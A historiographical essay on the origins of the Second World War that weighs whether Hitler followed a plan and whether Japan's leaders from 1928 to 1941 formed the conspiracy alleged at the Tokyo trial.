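Schuschnigg's plebiscite in Austria took Hitler by surprise, and the German army had to improvise its invasion orders in a few hours. But Hitler had been pressuring Austria for weeks. According to the judgment reprinted in Derechos' *Defining International Aggression*, on 12 February 1938 he threatened Schuschnigg with immediate invasion and made him give control of the police to Arthur Seyss-Inquart, an Austrian Nazi. On 11 March Schuschnigg agreed to cancel the plebiscite. That would have ended the crisis if the plebiscite had been its real cause,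 but Göring then demanded that Schuschnigg resign in favour of Seyss-Inquart. After Hitler had ordered the troops to march, Göring dictated a telegram for the new Austrian government to send, asking for German troops. Seyss-Inquart never sent it, but the German press quoted it.

Taylor's account of Czechoslovakia is weaker still. On 28 March 1938 Hitler met Konrad Henlein, the leader of the Sudeten Nazis, who left with instructions to make demands that the Czech government could not accept. Events did affect Hitler's timing. A draft directive of 20 May ruled out attacking Czechoslovakia in the near future without provocation. After the Czechs mobilised some troops and foreign newspapers reported that Hitler had backed down, he signed a new version on 30 May declaring his unalterable decision to smash the country soon. Hitler also helped bring about the events in Slovakia. He had ordered preparations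 to occupy the rest of the Czech lands in October 1938, and the following March he pressed the Slovak leader, Jozef Tiso, to declare independence.

Taylor's argument is stronger on Poland. From October 1938 Ribbentrop proposed that Poland let Danzig return to Germany, allow a German road and railway across its territory, and join Germany's pact against communism. Hitler may well have preferred Poland as a junior partner against the Soviet Union. He turned to war after the Poles had refused and Britain had promised to support them. Historians who believe Hitler followed a fixed order of conquest have to explain why he spent months trying to recruit Poland, the first country he fought.

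Koch separated two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the circumstances of 1939 were not entirely to Hitler's liking. The second is that they suited him so badly that he cannot have consciously risked a general war. The evidence for the first is strong, since Hitler hoped the pact with Moscow would keep Britain and France out of the war, but it does not establish the second. Hitler told his commanders in August that Germany had to accept the risk, and he attacked Poland knowing that Britain had promised to fight.

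Alan Bullock, Hitler's first major English biographer, took a position between Taylor's and Trevor-Roper's. In 1952 he had portrayed Hitler as an opportunist interested mainly in power. By 1967, when he lectured to the British Academy on the origins of the war, he thought Hitler had combined a consistent aim with complete opportunism in his methods. On this view, Hitler could wait for an opening in Austria, provoke one in Czechoslovakia and change his mind about Poland while still aiming to take land in the East. Bullock's account fits the diplomatic evidence better than either of theirs, but it leaves open how detailed the aim was and why Hitler was in such a hurry by 1939.

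In a 1964 essay, Mason criticised Taylor for treating foreign policy as a matter of diplomats and their dispatches and neglecting the difference that Nazi rule made. Mason thought rapid rearmament had created shortages and political strains in Germany, which helped to explain both the timing of the war and Hitler's readiness to gamble.

### A programme in stages

In the 1960s and 1970s some German historians went well beyond Bullock and argued that Hitler had followed a programme. Andreas Hillgruber set out its stages in a 1965 study of German strategy, and Klaus Hildebrand developed the argument in books on Hitler's colonial ambitions and foreign policy. In their view, Hitler first meant to dominate central Europe, defeat France and conquer the western Soviet Union, preferably with Britain as an ally or at least neutral. Germany would then acquire colonies and a large navy. A struggle with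 the United States for world supremacy would follow, perhaps after his death.

This argument rests on more than the passages in *Mein Kampf*. In a second book, which he dictated in 1928 but never published, Hitler discussed an alliance with Britain and a future contest with the United States. On 3 February 1933, four days after he became chancellor, he told senior officers that Germany might use its recovered strength to win new markets or, probably better, to conquer and Germanise land in the East. In August 1936 he wrote that the army and the economy must be ready for war within four years. In January 1939 he gave priority to a battle fleet that the shipyards could not finish before the mid-1940s and that would have been of little use against Poland or the Soviet Union.

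These sources span more than a decade and had different audiences, so Taylor's explanation that Hitler was talking for effect is hard to sustain. They are good evidence that Hitler had a lasting wish for land in the East and believed Germany would have to fight for it. They are much weaker evidence about the later stages, because his remarks about America were often vague and the naval programme could have been meant simply to threaten Britain.

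The order of the stages also kept changing. In the 1920s Hitler had hoped for an alliance with Britain, but by November 1937 he was treating it as an enemy. In August 1939 he made a pact with the Soviet Union, the country he most wanted to conquer. He admitted some of this uncertainty on 23 November 1939, when he told his commanders that the "decision to strike" had always been in him, but that he had not been clear whether to attack first in the east or in the west. The Nuremberg judges took this speech as proof that he had acted according to plan. But he was addressing generals who were reluctant to attack France, and he had good reason to make his past successes look planned.

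Historians who believe Hitler followed a programme reply that only his tactics changed, and the approach to the invasion of the Soviet Union is a good example for them. Koch points to a directive of 12 November 1940 that mentioned talks to clarify Soviet intentions, which suggests that Hitler was still exploring an arrangement with Moscow. But in the same directive Hitler ordered military preparations in the East to continue whatever the talks produced. He had also told his generals in July that a Soviet defeat would destroy Britain's last hope on the continent. The invasion therefore served both a twenty-year-old ambition and an immediate strategic need, and historians cannot cleanly separate the two.

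Gerhard Weinberg, who identified the second book among the captured papers, gave more weight to Hitler's wish for war itself. In his two-volume history of Nazi foreign policy, he argued that Hitler had wanted to fight Czechoslovakia in 1938, felt cheated by the Munich settlement and was determined not to let anyone negotiate him out of a war again. In August 1939 Hitler was afraid that somebody would propose a last-minute compromise. Weinberg's case does not depend on a timetable for world conquest, because a leader can be set on a war and remain flexible about its date, its pretext and even its first victim.

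### Rivalries and shortages

Martin Broszat and Hans Mommsen, two leading structuralists, thought such accounts relied too much on Hitler's words to explain what happened. Broszat argued in 1970 that living space had served for years as a slogan or symbol. It held together a movement whose supporters wanted incompatible things at home, and because it referred to a distant future, Hitler did not have to say exactly what he would do. The regime then had to keep moving towards the goal to preserve its energy, until its leaders found themselves carrying out the slogan literally. Mommsen described Hitler as in some respects a weak dictator, who avoided decisions and let subordinates compete. He thought the Nazi regime expanded because it could not settle into orderly government.

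Germany's policy in East Asia from 1936 to 1938, which followed no single design, is a good example of the disorder they had in mind. The Foreign Office and the army favoured China, which bought German weapons and employed German military advisers. Ribbentrop, who then ran a rival office, preferred Japan and negotiated the Anti-Comintern Pact with it in 1936. When Japan invaded China in the summer of 1937, Germany had commitments to both sides. Hitler did not choose between them until 1938, when he sided with Japan and withdrew the advisers.

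Structuralists have more trouble explaining the decisions for war. In 1938 Beck opposed an attack on Czechoslovakia and resigned in August after failing to rally the other generals against it. In the summer of 1939 Göring kept in contact with London through a Swedish businessman, hoping to avoid war with Britain. Several of Hitler's most powerful subordinates therefore wanted to take fewer risks than he did, so competition for his favour cannot by itself explain why Germany attacked.

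Mason's economic argument, which he developed at length in the 1970s, was better suited to explaining the timing. By 1938 rearmament had produced full employment and a shortage of workers. Employers bid against each other, wages rose despite official limits, and workers could change jobs or slow down with less fear of dismissal. The government could have cut consumption to pay for weapons, but Mason thought its leaders feared a repeat of the revolution of November 1918 and would not risk provoking the working class. Germany also lacked the foreign currency to buy enough food and raw materials. The regime could plunder conquered countries for the labour and goods it dared not take from its own people. On this view Hitler had always wanted a war, but the crisis at home pushed him into one in 1939.

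In 1987 Richard Overy tested the claim that a crisis at home pushed Germany into war in 1939. He found an economy under strain but not near collapse. The state controlled wages, prices, trade and investment, and could have slowed rearmament. Workers grumbled and sometimes resisted, but they did not threaten the regime. Overy also did not find ministers or generals urging war as a cure for unrest at home. He thought Hitler was preparing for a large war in the 1940s but went to war in 1939 because he expected a short campaign against an isolated Poland.

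Mason could cite Hitler's speech of 22 August 1939, in which he told his commanders that the economy could hold out for only a few more years. The speech shows that the leadership was worried about the economy. But a leader who thinks he has a few years left is not facing an immediate emergency, and Hitler was also trying to persuade hesitant officers that delay was dangerous. Overy's objections seriously weaken the claim that fear of the workers forced a war, but they don't rule out a different kind of economic pressure.

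Adam Tooze examined that pressure in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), an economic history of the Nazi regime. He agreed that domestic unrest had not driven Hitler to war and looked instead at the armed forces' supplies. Early in 1939 a lack of foreign currency forced deep cuts in the army's allocations of steel and other metals, which threatened the output of weapons and ammunition. Britain and France were rearming, and Hitler expected the United States to support them, so his military advantage was likely to shrink with every year he waited. The pact with Moscow improved his position by dividing his enemies and reducing the danger from a blockade.

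Tooze's account makes sense of both the dates in Hossbach's record and Hitler's failure to keep to them. In 1937 Hitler expected Germany's military advantage to shrink after 1943. By 1939 it was shrinking sooner than he had expected, partly because his own rearmament and his seizure of Prague had alarmed other countries. But the shrinking advantage mattered only to a government that meant to fight. A German leader who wanted peace could have dealt with the same shortages by ordering fewer guns, so the economic figures help to explain when Hitler went to war, but much less about why he wanted one.

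### Hitler's aims and his subordinates

Ian Kershaw, whose two-volume biography of Hitler appeared in 1998 and 2000, joined the two approaches by explaining how Hitler's aims became policy without a detailed plan. He took a phrase from a Nazi official, who told colleagues in 1934 that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer". Hitler set broad goals and rewarded people who pursued them boldly. Subordinates guessed what he wanted and competed to provide it, and their initiatives often took policy further and faster than any order he had given.

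The weeks after the November meeting fit this description. Blomberg objected to Hitler's ideas on 5 November, but in December his own ministry rewrote Case Green, the contingency plan for war with Czechoslovakia, to include an offensive. Hitler supplied a direction and a few scenarios, and his officers turned them into a military plan. Kershaw still held that Hitler made the largest foreign policy decisions himself and that Hitler's beliefs set the direction of the competition among his subordinates.

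Most historians now accept some version of this combination. Few defend Taylor's claim that Hitler had no aims beyond those of earlier German statesmen, or believe that he followed a detailed timetable. Recent biographers have tended to emphasize Hitler's personal role again. Peter Longerich presents him as an active dictator who intervened in many areas of policy, while Brendan Simms argues that he was preoccupied above all with Britain and the United States. Overy's *Blood and Ruins* (2021) describes Germany, Italy and Japan as latecomers that each tried to seize a territorial empire, and traces the world war to these separate attempts. Historians still disagree about how far Hitler's ambitions reached beyond Europe, and whether he saw the Western powers or the Soviet Union as the main enemy.

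The evidence for Hitler's aims is much stronger than the evidence that a group of leaders agreed on them. He wanted land in the East for roughly twenty years, but he changed his allies, targets and dates many times. He also increasingly made the main decisions alone. At the November 1937 meeting, he said that in other countries the subject would have gone before the full cabinet, but it was too important for his. The cabinet last met in February 1938, so after that ministers had no regular body in which to debate a war and agree on it.

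The five leaders Hitler addressed in 1937 make an odd group of conspirators, because three of them, Blomberg, Fritsch and Neurath, raised objections. All three had lost their posts within three months. Some historians think Hitler removed them because they had objected, but scandals brought down Blomberg and Fritsch, and he seems to have exploited those scandals without having planned them. Jodl and Seyss-Inquart, two defendants who had not been at the meeting, said in 1945 that they had known nothing about it, though both had an obvious interest in saying so. According to Nuremberg.media, Jodl said he had had "no idea of it at the time", and Seyss-Inquart said he would have thought twice about going along.

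They and their colleagues nevertheless shared many of Hitler's aims. Most of the generals and diplomats wanted a large army and the end of the Versailles settlement, and many wanted German dominance over central Europe. Their objections were usually about the danger of losing. They drafted the plans for particular attacks and carried them out, often knowing that Germany had no defensive reason to fight. This supports the Nuremberg judges' finding that there were many separate plans, each with its own group of people who knew about it and took part.

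After the war began, Hitler tried to keep those circles apart. In January 1940, the day after a German aircraft carrying papers about the attack in the west came down in Belgium, he issued a standing order on secrecy. No officer or official was to learn more about a secret matter than his task required, or to learn it earlier than necessary.

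## The evidence against a single Japanese plot

Japan had no equivalent of Hitler, who could keep his subordinates in separate circles because he was at the centre of all of them. The constitution gave supreme authority to the emperor, but by custom he approved what his advisers had agreed and rarely imposed a decision. When the advisers disagreed, no one below him could overrule them. Historians have therefore had to work out who was making the decisions at each point, and the answer changes a good deal between 1928 and 1941.

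### A government without a centre

Article 11 of the 1889 constitution, reproduced in Constitute Project's *Japan 1889 Historical*, gave the emperor "the supreme command of the army and navy." The services took this to mean that they answered to the emperor, not the cabinet, on anything involving military operations. Regulations of December 1885, described by the military history website Weapons and Warfare, had already let the army's chief of staff report to the throne on secret matters without telling civilian ministers. The navy later won the same access for its general staff. The emperor thus had two sets of military advisers, and neither had to share its plans with the prime minister or the other.

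The army could also block a cabinet or bring one down. Every cabinet needed an army minister and a navy minister, and from May 1936 only serving officers could fill those posts, as before 1913. A service that disliked a government could withdraw its minister and refuse to name another. In January 1937 the emperor asked General Ugaki, who had cut four army divisions in the 1920s, to form a cabinet. The army refused to name a minister, so he had to give up. In July 1940 the army brought down Admiral Yonai Mitsumasa's cabinet by having the army minister resign.

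Prime ministers were weak even against their civilian colleagues. They could not dismiss a minister who refused to resign, as the historian Moriyama Atsushi explains in Yamauchi and Hosoya's *Modern Japan's Place in World History* (2023), a collection based on lectures to Liberal Democratic Party politicians. To remove one minister, a prime minister had to resign with his whole cabinet and hope that the emperor would ask him to form another.

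The army was preparing to fight the Soviet Union on the Asian mainland, while the navy was preparing to fight the United States in the Pacific. They competed for money and steel, and each needed its own enemy to justify its share. Officials who drafted national policy had to satisfy both, so they often wrote papers that each service could read as approval of its own plans. The statement of August 1936, which set aims both on the mainland and in the southern seas, was partly such a compromise.

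Eighteen cabinets held office during the period covered by Count 1.

| Prime minister | Took office | Why the cabinet fell |
|---|---|---|
| Tanaka Giichi | April 1927 | Lost the emperor's confidence over the killing of Zhang Zuolin |
| Hamaguchi Osachi | July 1929 | A right-wing gunman wounded the prime minister |
| Wakatsuki Reijirō | April 1931 | Divisions over Manchuria and a proposed coalition |
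| Inukai Tsuyoshi | December 1931 | Naval officers murdered the prime minister |
| Saitō Makoto | May 1932 | Financial scandal |
| Okada Keisuke | July 1934 | Army revolt of February 1936 |
| Hirota Kōki | March 1936 | Quarrel between the army and parliament |
| Hayashi Senjūrō | February 1937 | Election defeat |
| Konoe Fumimaro | June 1937 | Deadlock over China and an alliance with Germany |
| Hiranuma Kiichirō | January 1939 | Germany's pact with the Soviet Union |
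| Abe Nobuyuki | August 1939 | Lost the support of parliament and the army |
| Yonai Mitsumasa | January 1940 | The army minister resigned |
| Konoe Fumimaro | July 1940 | Resigned to remove the foreign minister |
| Konoe Fumimaro | July 1941 | Deadlock over war with the United States |
| Tōjō Hideki | October 1941 | Military defeats, above all the loss of Saipan |
| Koiso Kuniaki | July 1944 | Further defeats |
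| Suzuki Kantarō | April 1945 | Surrender |
| Higashikuni Naruhiko | August 1945 | Still in office when the period ended |

Only four of these sixteen men were defendants at Tokyo: Hirota, Hiranuma, Koiso and Tōjō. Konoe, who led three of the cabinets, killed himself in December 1945. The majority's theory that conspirators fought their way to power fits the cabinets that fell in 1932 and 1940 much better than those that fell over a scandal, an election or a treaty between two foreign countries.

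The turnover alone does not rule out a plot. Evidence of one would have to come from the decisions themselves.

### The murder of Zhang Zuolin, 1928

Colonel Kōmoto Daisaku of the Kwantung Army's staff planned the explosion that killed Zhang, and a captain and a lieutenant helped carry it out. Historians disagree about how much their commander knew. Chiang Kai-shek's army was driving Zhang out of northern China. Tanaka's cabinet still hoped to work with Zhang and wanted him to withdraw peacefully to Manchuria, but Kōmoto thought he was no longer any use to Japan.

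In Yamauchi and Hosoya's collection, Kobayashi Michihiko argues that Kōmoto wanted only to replace Zhang with his son, Zhang Xueliang, and did not at first intend to separate Manchuria from China. Others think he also hoped for disorder that would give the Kwantung Army an excuse to occupy Mukden. Either way, he failed. The army did not occupy the city, and the son he had hoped to control joined forces with Chiang's government that December.

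Tanaka at first meant to put the killers on trial. According to Kobayashi, the army's senior generals agreed with Tanaka, and he backed down because hardliners in his own party and the civil service objected. Many other historians blame the army more for the cover-up. Kōmoto received only an administrative punishment, and the emperor was so angry at Tanaka's handling of the affair that the cabinet resigned in July 1929.

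The Tokyo judges heard about Kōmoto from other people. He was in China during the trial and died there in 1955 as a prisoner of the Communist government. A Japanese magazine published a confession in his name in 1954, but a relative had written it up, so historians have to treat its details with care.

Danny Orbach used recollections of this kind, together with army records and diaries, in *Curse on This Country* (2017), a history of disobedience in the Japanese army. He traces the disobedience to the 1860s, when rebellious samurai overthrew the old regime and founded the modern state. Their successors found it hard to punish officers who broke the rules for patriotic reasons. On this view, the lenient treatment of Kōmoto mattered because other officers learned from it what they could get away with. This connects 1928 to 1931, but not in the way Count 1 alleged, because Kōmoto's treatment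 could have encouraged the later officers even if they had never conspired with him or met him.

Japanese policy then moved in the opposite direction for two years. Hamaguchi and Wakatsuki offered to train Chinese police officials and lifted a ban on selling arms to Chiang's government and to Zhang Xueliang. In January 1930 Hamaguchi put Japan back on the gold standard, which required a stable East Asia and tight control of army spending. He also signed a treaty limiting the navy, despite furious objections that he had infringed the emperor's right of command.

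If there was a conspiracy in these years, most of its members were outside the cabinet. The likeliest candidates are the study groups that ambitious young officers formed in 1927 and 1928 to discuss Manchuria and how to organise the country for total war. Historians who stress continuity treat these groups as important. *Planning for War*, an article on the army's elite staff officers, quotes the groups' leading thinker, Nagata Tetsuzan, on the sacrifices a modern war would demand. But Kobayashi points out that Nagata seriously doubted whether seizing Manchuria was worth the risk of war. Kobayashi also thinks the groups' early ideas about total war assumed that party politicians would remain in charge.

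### The plot at Mukden, 1931

The explosion of 18 September 1931 was the work of a conspiracy in the ordinary sense. Its chief planners were two Kwantung Army staff officers, Itagaki Seishirō and Ishiwara Kanji. They thought the cabinet's hope of settling disputes with China through trade was an illusion. Ishiwara believed that whoever ruled Manchuria would be tempted to intervene in the wars of northern China, and that Japan would have no security in Manchuria until it separated the region from the rest of China.

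Kobayashi puts the Kwantung Army at 8,800 men, without the transport units it needed to fight far from the railway, against about 220,000 Chinese troops. The planners expected the Chinese army to collapse if they struck its headquarters at Mukden first. One of their lieutenants set off a charge beside the railway. It did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards, and the attack on the city began that night.

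Several other people knew of the plan, including some officers at Mukden, a staff officer with the Japanese garrison in Korea, and members of Hashimoto's circle and their sympathisers in Tokyo. Most historians think the Kwantung Army's commander, Honjō Shigeru, who had arrived only that summer, did not know the details. In 1956 one of the plotters, Hanaya Tadashi, published an account of the preparations.

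The cabinet tried to contain the fighting by announcing a policy of "non-expansion" and refusing the Kwantung Army's request for more troops. The commander in Korea, Hayashi Senjūrō, then sent a brigade across the border without the emperor's order, which was plainly illegal. Wakatsuki accepted the move on 21 September, on condition that the Kwantung Army pull back to the land along the railway. Hayashi went unpunished and became prime minister five years later.

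By November the government was having some success in restraining its troops in Manchuria. The emperor had delegated part of his authority to the army's chief of staff, Kanaya Hanzō, so Kanaya could send binding orders to troops in the field at once. He used this power to halt one advance in the north, order troops back from Qiqihar, and turn round a brigade marching on Jinzhou in the south. On 2 December Ishiwara gave up on an independent Manchuria and suggested that Japan administer the region for the League of Nations.

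An American press briefing helped rescue the plotters. On 28 November the US secretary of state, Henry Stimson, told reporters that the Japanese foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, had assured him there would be no attack on Jinzhou. Shidehara's critics accused him of revealing military operations and usurping the emperor's command. The uproar destroyed the authority of the ministers and generals who had been restraining the Kwantung Army, and the cabinet soon fell. Araki Sadao, the army minister in Inukai's new cabinet, favoured the plotters. The Kwantung Army took Jinzhou on 3 January 1932. The cabinet permitted the operation partly to stop the Japanese garrison at Tianjin from attacking on its own and spreading the war into northern China.

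Kobayashi may overstate how close the cabinet came to winning. The Kwantung Army already held Mukden and other important towns, and the public was enthusiastic. Ministers who wanted to keep order in Manchuria had also let in fresh troops, which Ishiwara promptly sent towards Jinzhou. But even this successful plot depended on events the plotters had not arranged. If they could not be sure of getting beyond the railway zone in November 1931, it is hard to believe they were carrying out the first stage of a settled plan against China, Britain and the United States.

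Ogata Sadako, a great-granddaughter of the murdered Inukai, reached a similar view in *Defiance in Manchuria* (1964). One of her main sources was a confidential log kept by Katakura Tadashi, a captain on the Kwantung Army's staff. The Tokyo judges did not have this log, which let her follow the plotters' arguments almost day by day. She described a three-way contest between the officers in Manchuria, the army's leaders in Tokyo and the cabinet, in which the plotters adjusted their aims as they met resistance. Some had wanted Japan to annex Manchuria, but within four days of the explosion they had settled for a nominally independent state because their superiors would not accept annexation.

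### From a skirmish to a war, 1937

On the night of 7 July 1937 a Japanese company was on manoeuvres near the Marco Polo Bridge when it came under fire. One soldier was missing at roll call, but he soon turned up unharmed. Chinese and Japanese troops fought the next morning, and nobody has established who fired the first shots. Historians have looked for evidence that Japanese officers staged the incident, as they had at Mukden in 1931, but have found nothing convincing.

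Local commanders agreed to a ceasefire on 11 July. On the same day Konoe's cabinet approved sending reinforcements from Japan and announced the decision, which made it harder for either side to back down. In 1931 the cabinet had tried to stop officers in the field, but in 1937 it helped escalate the fighting.

Ishiwara, who now directed operations at the General Staff in Tokyo, was the chief opponent of a wider war. He wanted years of peace in which to build up industry for a war with the Soviet Union, and he feared that the army would get bogged down in China as Napoleon's had in Spain. His critics, including his own subordinate Mutō Akira and Tanaka Shin'ichi at the army ministry, thought a short, hard blow would bring Chiang to terms. Ishiwara's own record made it hard for him to demand restraint. When he had tried to restrain officers in Inner Mongolia the year before, Mutō reportedly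 told him that they were only following the example he had set in Manchuria.

Fighting resumed in the north at the end of July. In August it spread to Shanghai, where Chiang chose to make a stand and sent his best divisions against the small Japanese naval force. Navy leaders who had favoured restraint now demanded troops to rescue their men. Ishiwara lost his post in September. The Japanese took Nanjing in December.

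Germany's ambassador had meanwhile been carrying peace terms between the two sides. At a meeting of military and civilian leaders on 15 January 1938, the army's deputy chief of staff, Tada Hayao, begged for the talks to continue. Konoe, the foreign minister Hirota and the service ministers wanted to end them. Tada gave way when they warned him that the cabinet might fall, and the next day Konoe declared that Japan would have no more dealings with Chiang's government. The General Staff, which had supposedly sheltered the conspiracy since the 1920s, had argued for peace against the civilians. The episode also strengthens the case against Hirota, since he helped choose a longer war when the General Staff wanted to keep negotiating.

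The Tokyo majority treated the fighting of 1937 as a continuation of the earlier aggression, in a finding reproduced by History Room, and they were right that it had earlier causes. The Kwantung Army and its allies had spent several years trying to detach the northern provinces from Chiang's control, and he had good reason to think that another concession would lead to further demands. But the decision-makers had changed, and the man who had done most to start the conquest of Manchuria now opposed the fighting and was trying to end it.

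*Japan's Decision to Go to War*, a Willamette University course page, describes these events with the phrase "Sliding into War," taken from James McClain's textbook. The phrase reflects the lack of a timetable but makes the process sound passive. Ministers approved the reinforcements, set the terms for China and broke off the talks, each time against the advice of some colleagues.

James Crowley put these official decisions at the centre of *Japan's Quest for Autonomy* (1966), which drew on foreign ministry papers and on army and navy files that the Americans had taken to Washington. The court had seen only some of them. Crowley rejected both the idea of a conspiracy and the common excuse that runaway officers had dragged a reluctant government along. In his account, cabinets and general staffs made policy through normal procedures, in pursuit of what they called national security. They believed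 Japan had to be strong enough to hold off the Soviet Union, the American navy and Chinese nationalism all at once. No country with Japan's resources could do that, so each advance created a new danger to guard against.

Crowley's critics thought he accepted the language of security too readily. Planners who define security as control over their neighbours will always consider an attack defensive. That is a fair objection to his tone, but it does not support the claim of a plot dating from 1928. If he was right about how the decisions were made, responsible ministers chose aggression openly, in minuted meetings, rather than through a secret society.

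### War with the United States, 1940–41

Germany's victories in the spring of 1940 led to the last of the four decisions. On 27 July the new Konoe cabinet and the military chiefs adopted a policy paper that allowed for the use of force in Southeast Asia. Moriyama calls it vague and hurried, and those who had drafted it immediately disagreed about what it meant. The Army General Staff was ready to fight Britain if that would speed its collapse. The navy welcomed the turn south, partly because it strengthened the case for more ships, but regarded war with the United States as unthinkable.

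Much of the argument was about whether Japan could attack Britain's colonies without bringing the United States into the war. The army thought it could, but the navy was sure it could not. Unable to agree, they settled for extending Japan's influence in Thailand and French Indochina by means short of war. Even this limited plan stalled because the foreign minister, Matsuoka Yōsuke, would not cooperate.

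Matsuoka's conduct is hard to fit into any plan. He negotiated the alliance with Germany and Italy almost alone and seems to have hoped to bring in the Soviet Union against Britain and the United States. When the army and navy asked for bases in southern Indochina, he replied that there was no point unless they were ready to seize Singapore. Moriyama suspects that Matsuoka was bluffing because he guessed they were not. In April 1941 he signed a neutrality pact with Moscow. When Germany attacked the Soviet Union two months later, he urged Japan to attack it too.

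The army and navy decided to call Matsuoka's bluff by sounding more warlike than he did. On 2 July 1941 a conference before the emperor approved a paper that committed Japan to prepare for war with Britain and the United States. In Moriyama's reading, staff officers wrote that commitment mainly to overcome Matsuoka's objections to the bases, and few of them expected the bases to provoke the Americans. A prosecutor could still easily present it as the moment when Japan chose war. The same paper provided for action in the north and the south, depending on how the German campaign went. The army began to mobilise half a million men for a possible attack on the Soviet Union, while the Army Ministry and General Staff argued about how weak the Soviet forces would have to be before it attacked.

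Konoe resigned on 16 July to get rid of Matsuoka and returned two days later with a more moderate foreign minister. The new cabinet still went ahead with the occupation of southern Indochina, and the American response took it completely by surprise. Roosevelt froze Japan's assets without formally ordering a complete embargo, but no more oil arrived. Japan had enough oil for two years of peace or about eighteen months of war. Naval officers who had used a hypothetical war to justify their budget now faced a shrinking stock of fuel, and some began to argue that Japan should fight while it still could.

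On 6 September another conference before the emperor resolved to go to war if diplomacy had not succeeded by early October. The emperor showed his displeasure by reading aloud a poem by his grandfather about the seas as brothers. Konoe hoped to meet Roosevelt and strike a bargain that the emperor could approve before the army could object, but the Americans refused to meet without a prior agreement. Navy leaders privately doubted that they could win but would not tell the army, which might have taken the navy's share of the steel if they admitted that they could not fight.

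The chief American demand was that Japan withdraw its troops from China, and the army refused. Tōjō, then army minister, told the cabinet on 14 October that this was the central issue. He thought that giving up Japan's position in China would endanger its control of Manchuria and then of Korea. His argument is the strongest link between the war of 1941 and the conquest of Manchuria in 1931, but that conquest could have helped cause the attack on Pearl Harbor even if Ishiwara and Itagaki had not planned the attack in 1931.

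When Konoe resigned, the emperor made Tōjō prime minister and ordered a fresh review of the whole question, which lasted from 23 October until the early hours of 2 November. The ministers and chiefs of staff considered seizing the oil of the Dutch East Indies, making a deal with Washington, or enduring the embargo and waiting. The foreign minister, Tōgō, and the finance minister, Kaya Okinori, argued against war. The navy minister, Shimada, and the head of the planning board, Suzuki Teiichi, also opposed it at first, but changed their minds after officials produced optimistic forecasts of how much shipping Japan could build and would lose.

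Admiral Nagano Osami, the navy's chief of staff, could not promise victory and said the outlook after the second year was uncertain. He still insisted that it would be better to fight now than later. Moriyama compares the leaders to people who take a reckless gamble to avoid a certain loss. Waiting seemed to guarantee that Japan would run out of oil, and whoever had advised waiting would be blamed. War offered some hope, as long as the leaders did not look closely at what might happen in the third year.

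No single group both chose the war and designed its opening attack. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who commanded the Combined Fleet, conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, although he had opposed the alliance with Germany and thought Japan would lose a long war with the United States. The Naval General Staff considered his plan too risky and accepted it only in October 1941, after he threatened to resign.

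Some of the same people took part in both 1937 and 1941, as one would expect if there had been a single plot. Mutō and Tanaka Shin'ichi, the two officers who had argued for hitting China hard in 1937, held senior army posts in the autumn of 1941. But by then they disagreed, with Tanaka pressing for war and Mutō trying to keep the negotiations alive. The Tokyo judges convicted Mutō of the conspiracy, while Tanaka never stood trial.

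### The records that the court did not have

The Tokyo judges knew most of the formal decisions of 1941 but knew much less about how the leaders had reached them. Sugiyama Hajime, the army's chief of staff, had kept notes on what each man said at the conferences. He killed himself in September 1945, and his notes survived the burning of the army's files but never reached the court. They were published in 1967, and Nobutaka Ike's English translation of many of them came out the same year. The army staff's confidential war diary, in which the officers who drafted policy recorded their frustrations with the navy and with Matsuoka, was published in full only in 1998.

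*What Are Class A War Criminals?* lists Matsuoka and Nagano as the defendants who died during the trial. Their deaths ended the cases against them, so the judges never had to decide whether Matsuoka could have quarrelled with the armed services and still been part of a common plan.

Robert Butow wrote *Tojo and the Coming of the War* (1961) before Sugiyama's notes were published. He relied heavily on the trial record, including evidence and interrogations that the judges had made little use of, and added Japanese memoirs and interviews with survivors. He portrayed Tōjō as a capable, narrow army administrator who reached the top late and never controlled the navy. Middle-ranking officers drafted many of the policies that their superiors presented as their own. Butow did not think this excused Tōjō, who had argued for war and then led the country into it. But the court's picture of a small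 group directing events from above was hard to reconcile with a system in which much of the pressure came from below.

*The Road to the Pacific War*, a seven-volume study by a team of Japanese scholars, went much further. The Japan Association of International Relations sponsored it, and the Asahi newspaper company published it in 1962 and 1963 with a supplement of documents. The scholars used surviving army and navy files, Sugiyama's notes, private papers and interviews with former officers. Their detailed account of the Mukden plot confirmed much of what the court had found about 1931. For later years, they showed that the policies recorded in official papers were often compromises between rival offices. They also found that some middle-ranking naval officers had pushed hard for war in 1941, which damaged the navy's reputation as the moderate service.

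These sources also have weaknesses. Many of the officers who gave interviews had reason to blame dead colleagues or the other service, and a man who had helped start a disastrous war might prefer to remember confusion rather than intent. The notes and diaries written at the time are stronger evidence, because they record the same disagreements and the men who wrote them were not preparing a defence.

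Eri Hotta's *Japan 1941* (2013) concentrates on the last months of peace, drawing on the conference notes and on diaries and memoirs published since the trial. She argues that most of the leaders doubted Japan could defeat the United States and that few actively wanted to try. In August 1941, a team of young officials at a government institute simulated the war and forecast defeat, and Tōjō listened to their findings. Hotta blames the decision to go to war on leaders who voiced their doubts in private, agreed to deadlines in meetings and hoped somebody else would take responsibility for backing down.

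### Men who said they had opposed it all

The political theorist Maruyama Masao had described this habit soon after the trial. He took part in a discussion among Japanese scholars on 13 December 1948, a month after the verdicts. Futamura's *Japanese Societal Attitudes Towards the Tokyo Trial* reports that the participants saw defects in the trial's law and procedure but generally approved of it as a lesson about war and peace. She adds that many others in Japan doubted that eighteen years of policy had been coherent enough to call a conspiracy.

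Maruyama drew his evidence from the defendants' testimony, which he analysed in a 1949 essay on the wartime leaders' thought and behaviour. He was struck by how many said they had personally opposed the policies they carried out. Koiso, for example, claimed to have opposed the coup plots of 1931, the seizure of Manchuria and the alliance with Germany. When the prosecution asked why he had kept accepting high office, he answered that a Japanese official put his own opinions aside once the state had settled its policy.

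Maruyama found two excuses in much of this testimony: that events had already gone too far to change, and that the matter was outside the speaker's official duties. A minister could say that the General Staff ran operations, and the General Staff could say that ministers set policy. Maruyama called the result a system of irresponsibility and contrasted these men with Göring, who had boasted at Nuremberg of what he had done.

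Maruyama traced the habit to the emperor's place in the state. In the British sociologist Ronald Dore's summary of the argument (*Maruyama and Japanese Thought*), the emperor was the source of all value and power, so even generals and statesmen thought they were passing on authority from above. They accepted what runaway officers had done in Manchuria and China, and none of them seemed to control his own fate. Dore was not sure Maruyama's explanation was quite right. He thought individuals had lost themselves in their group of colleagues at least as much as in obedience to superiors. The conferences of 1941 tend to support Dore, because the leaders there seem to have feared embarrassing each other and their services more than disobeying the emperor, who was visibly reluctant.

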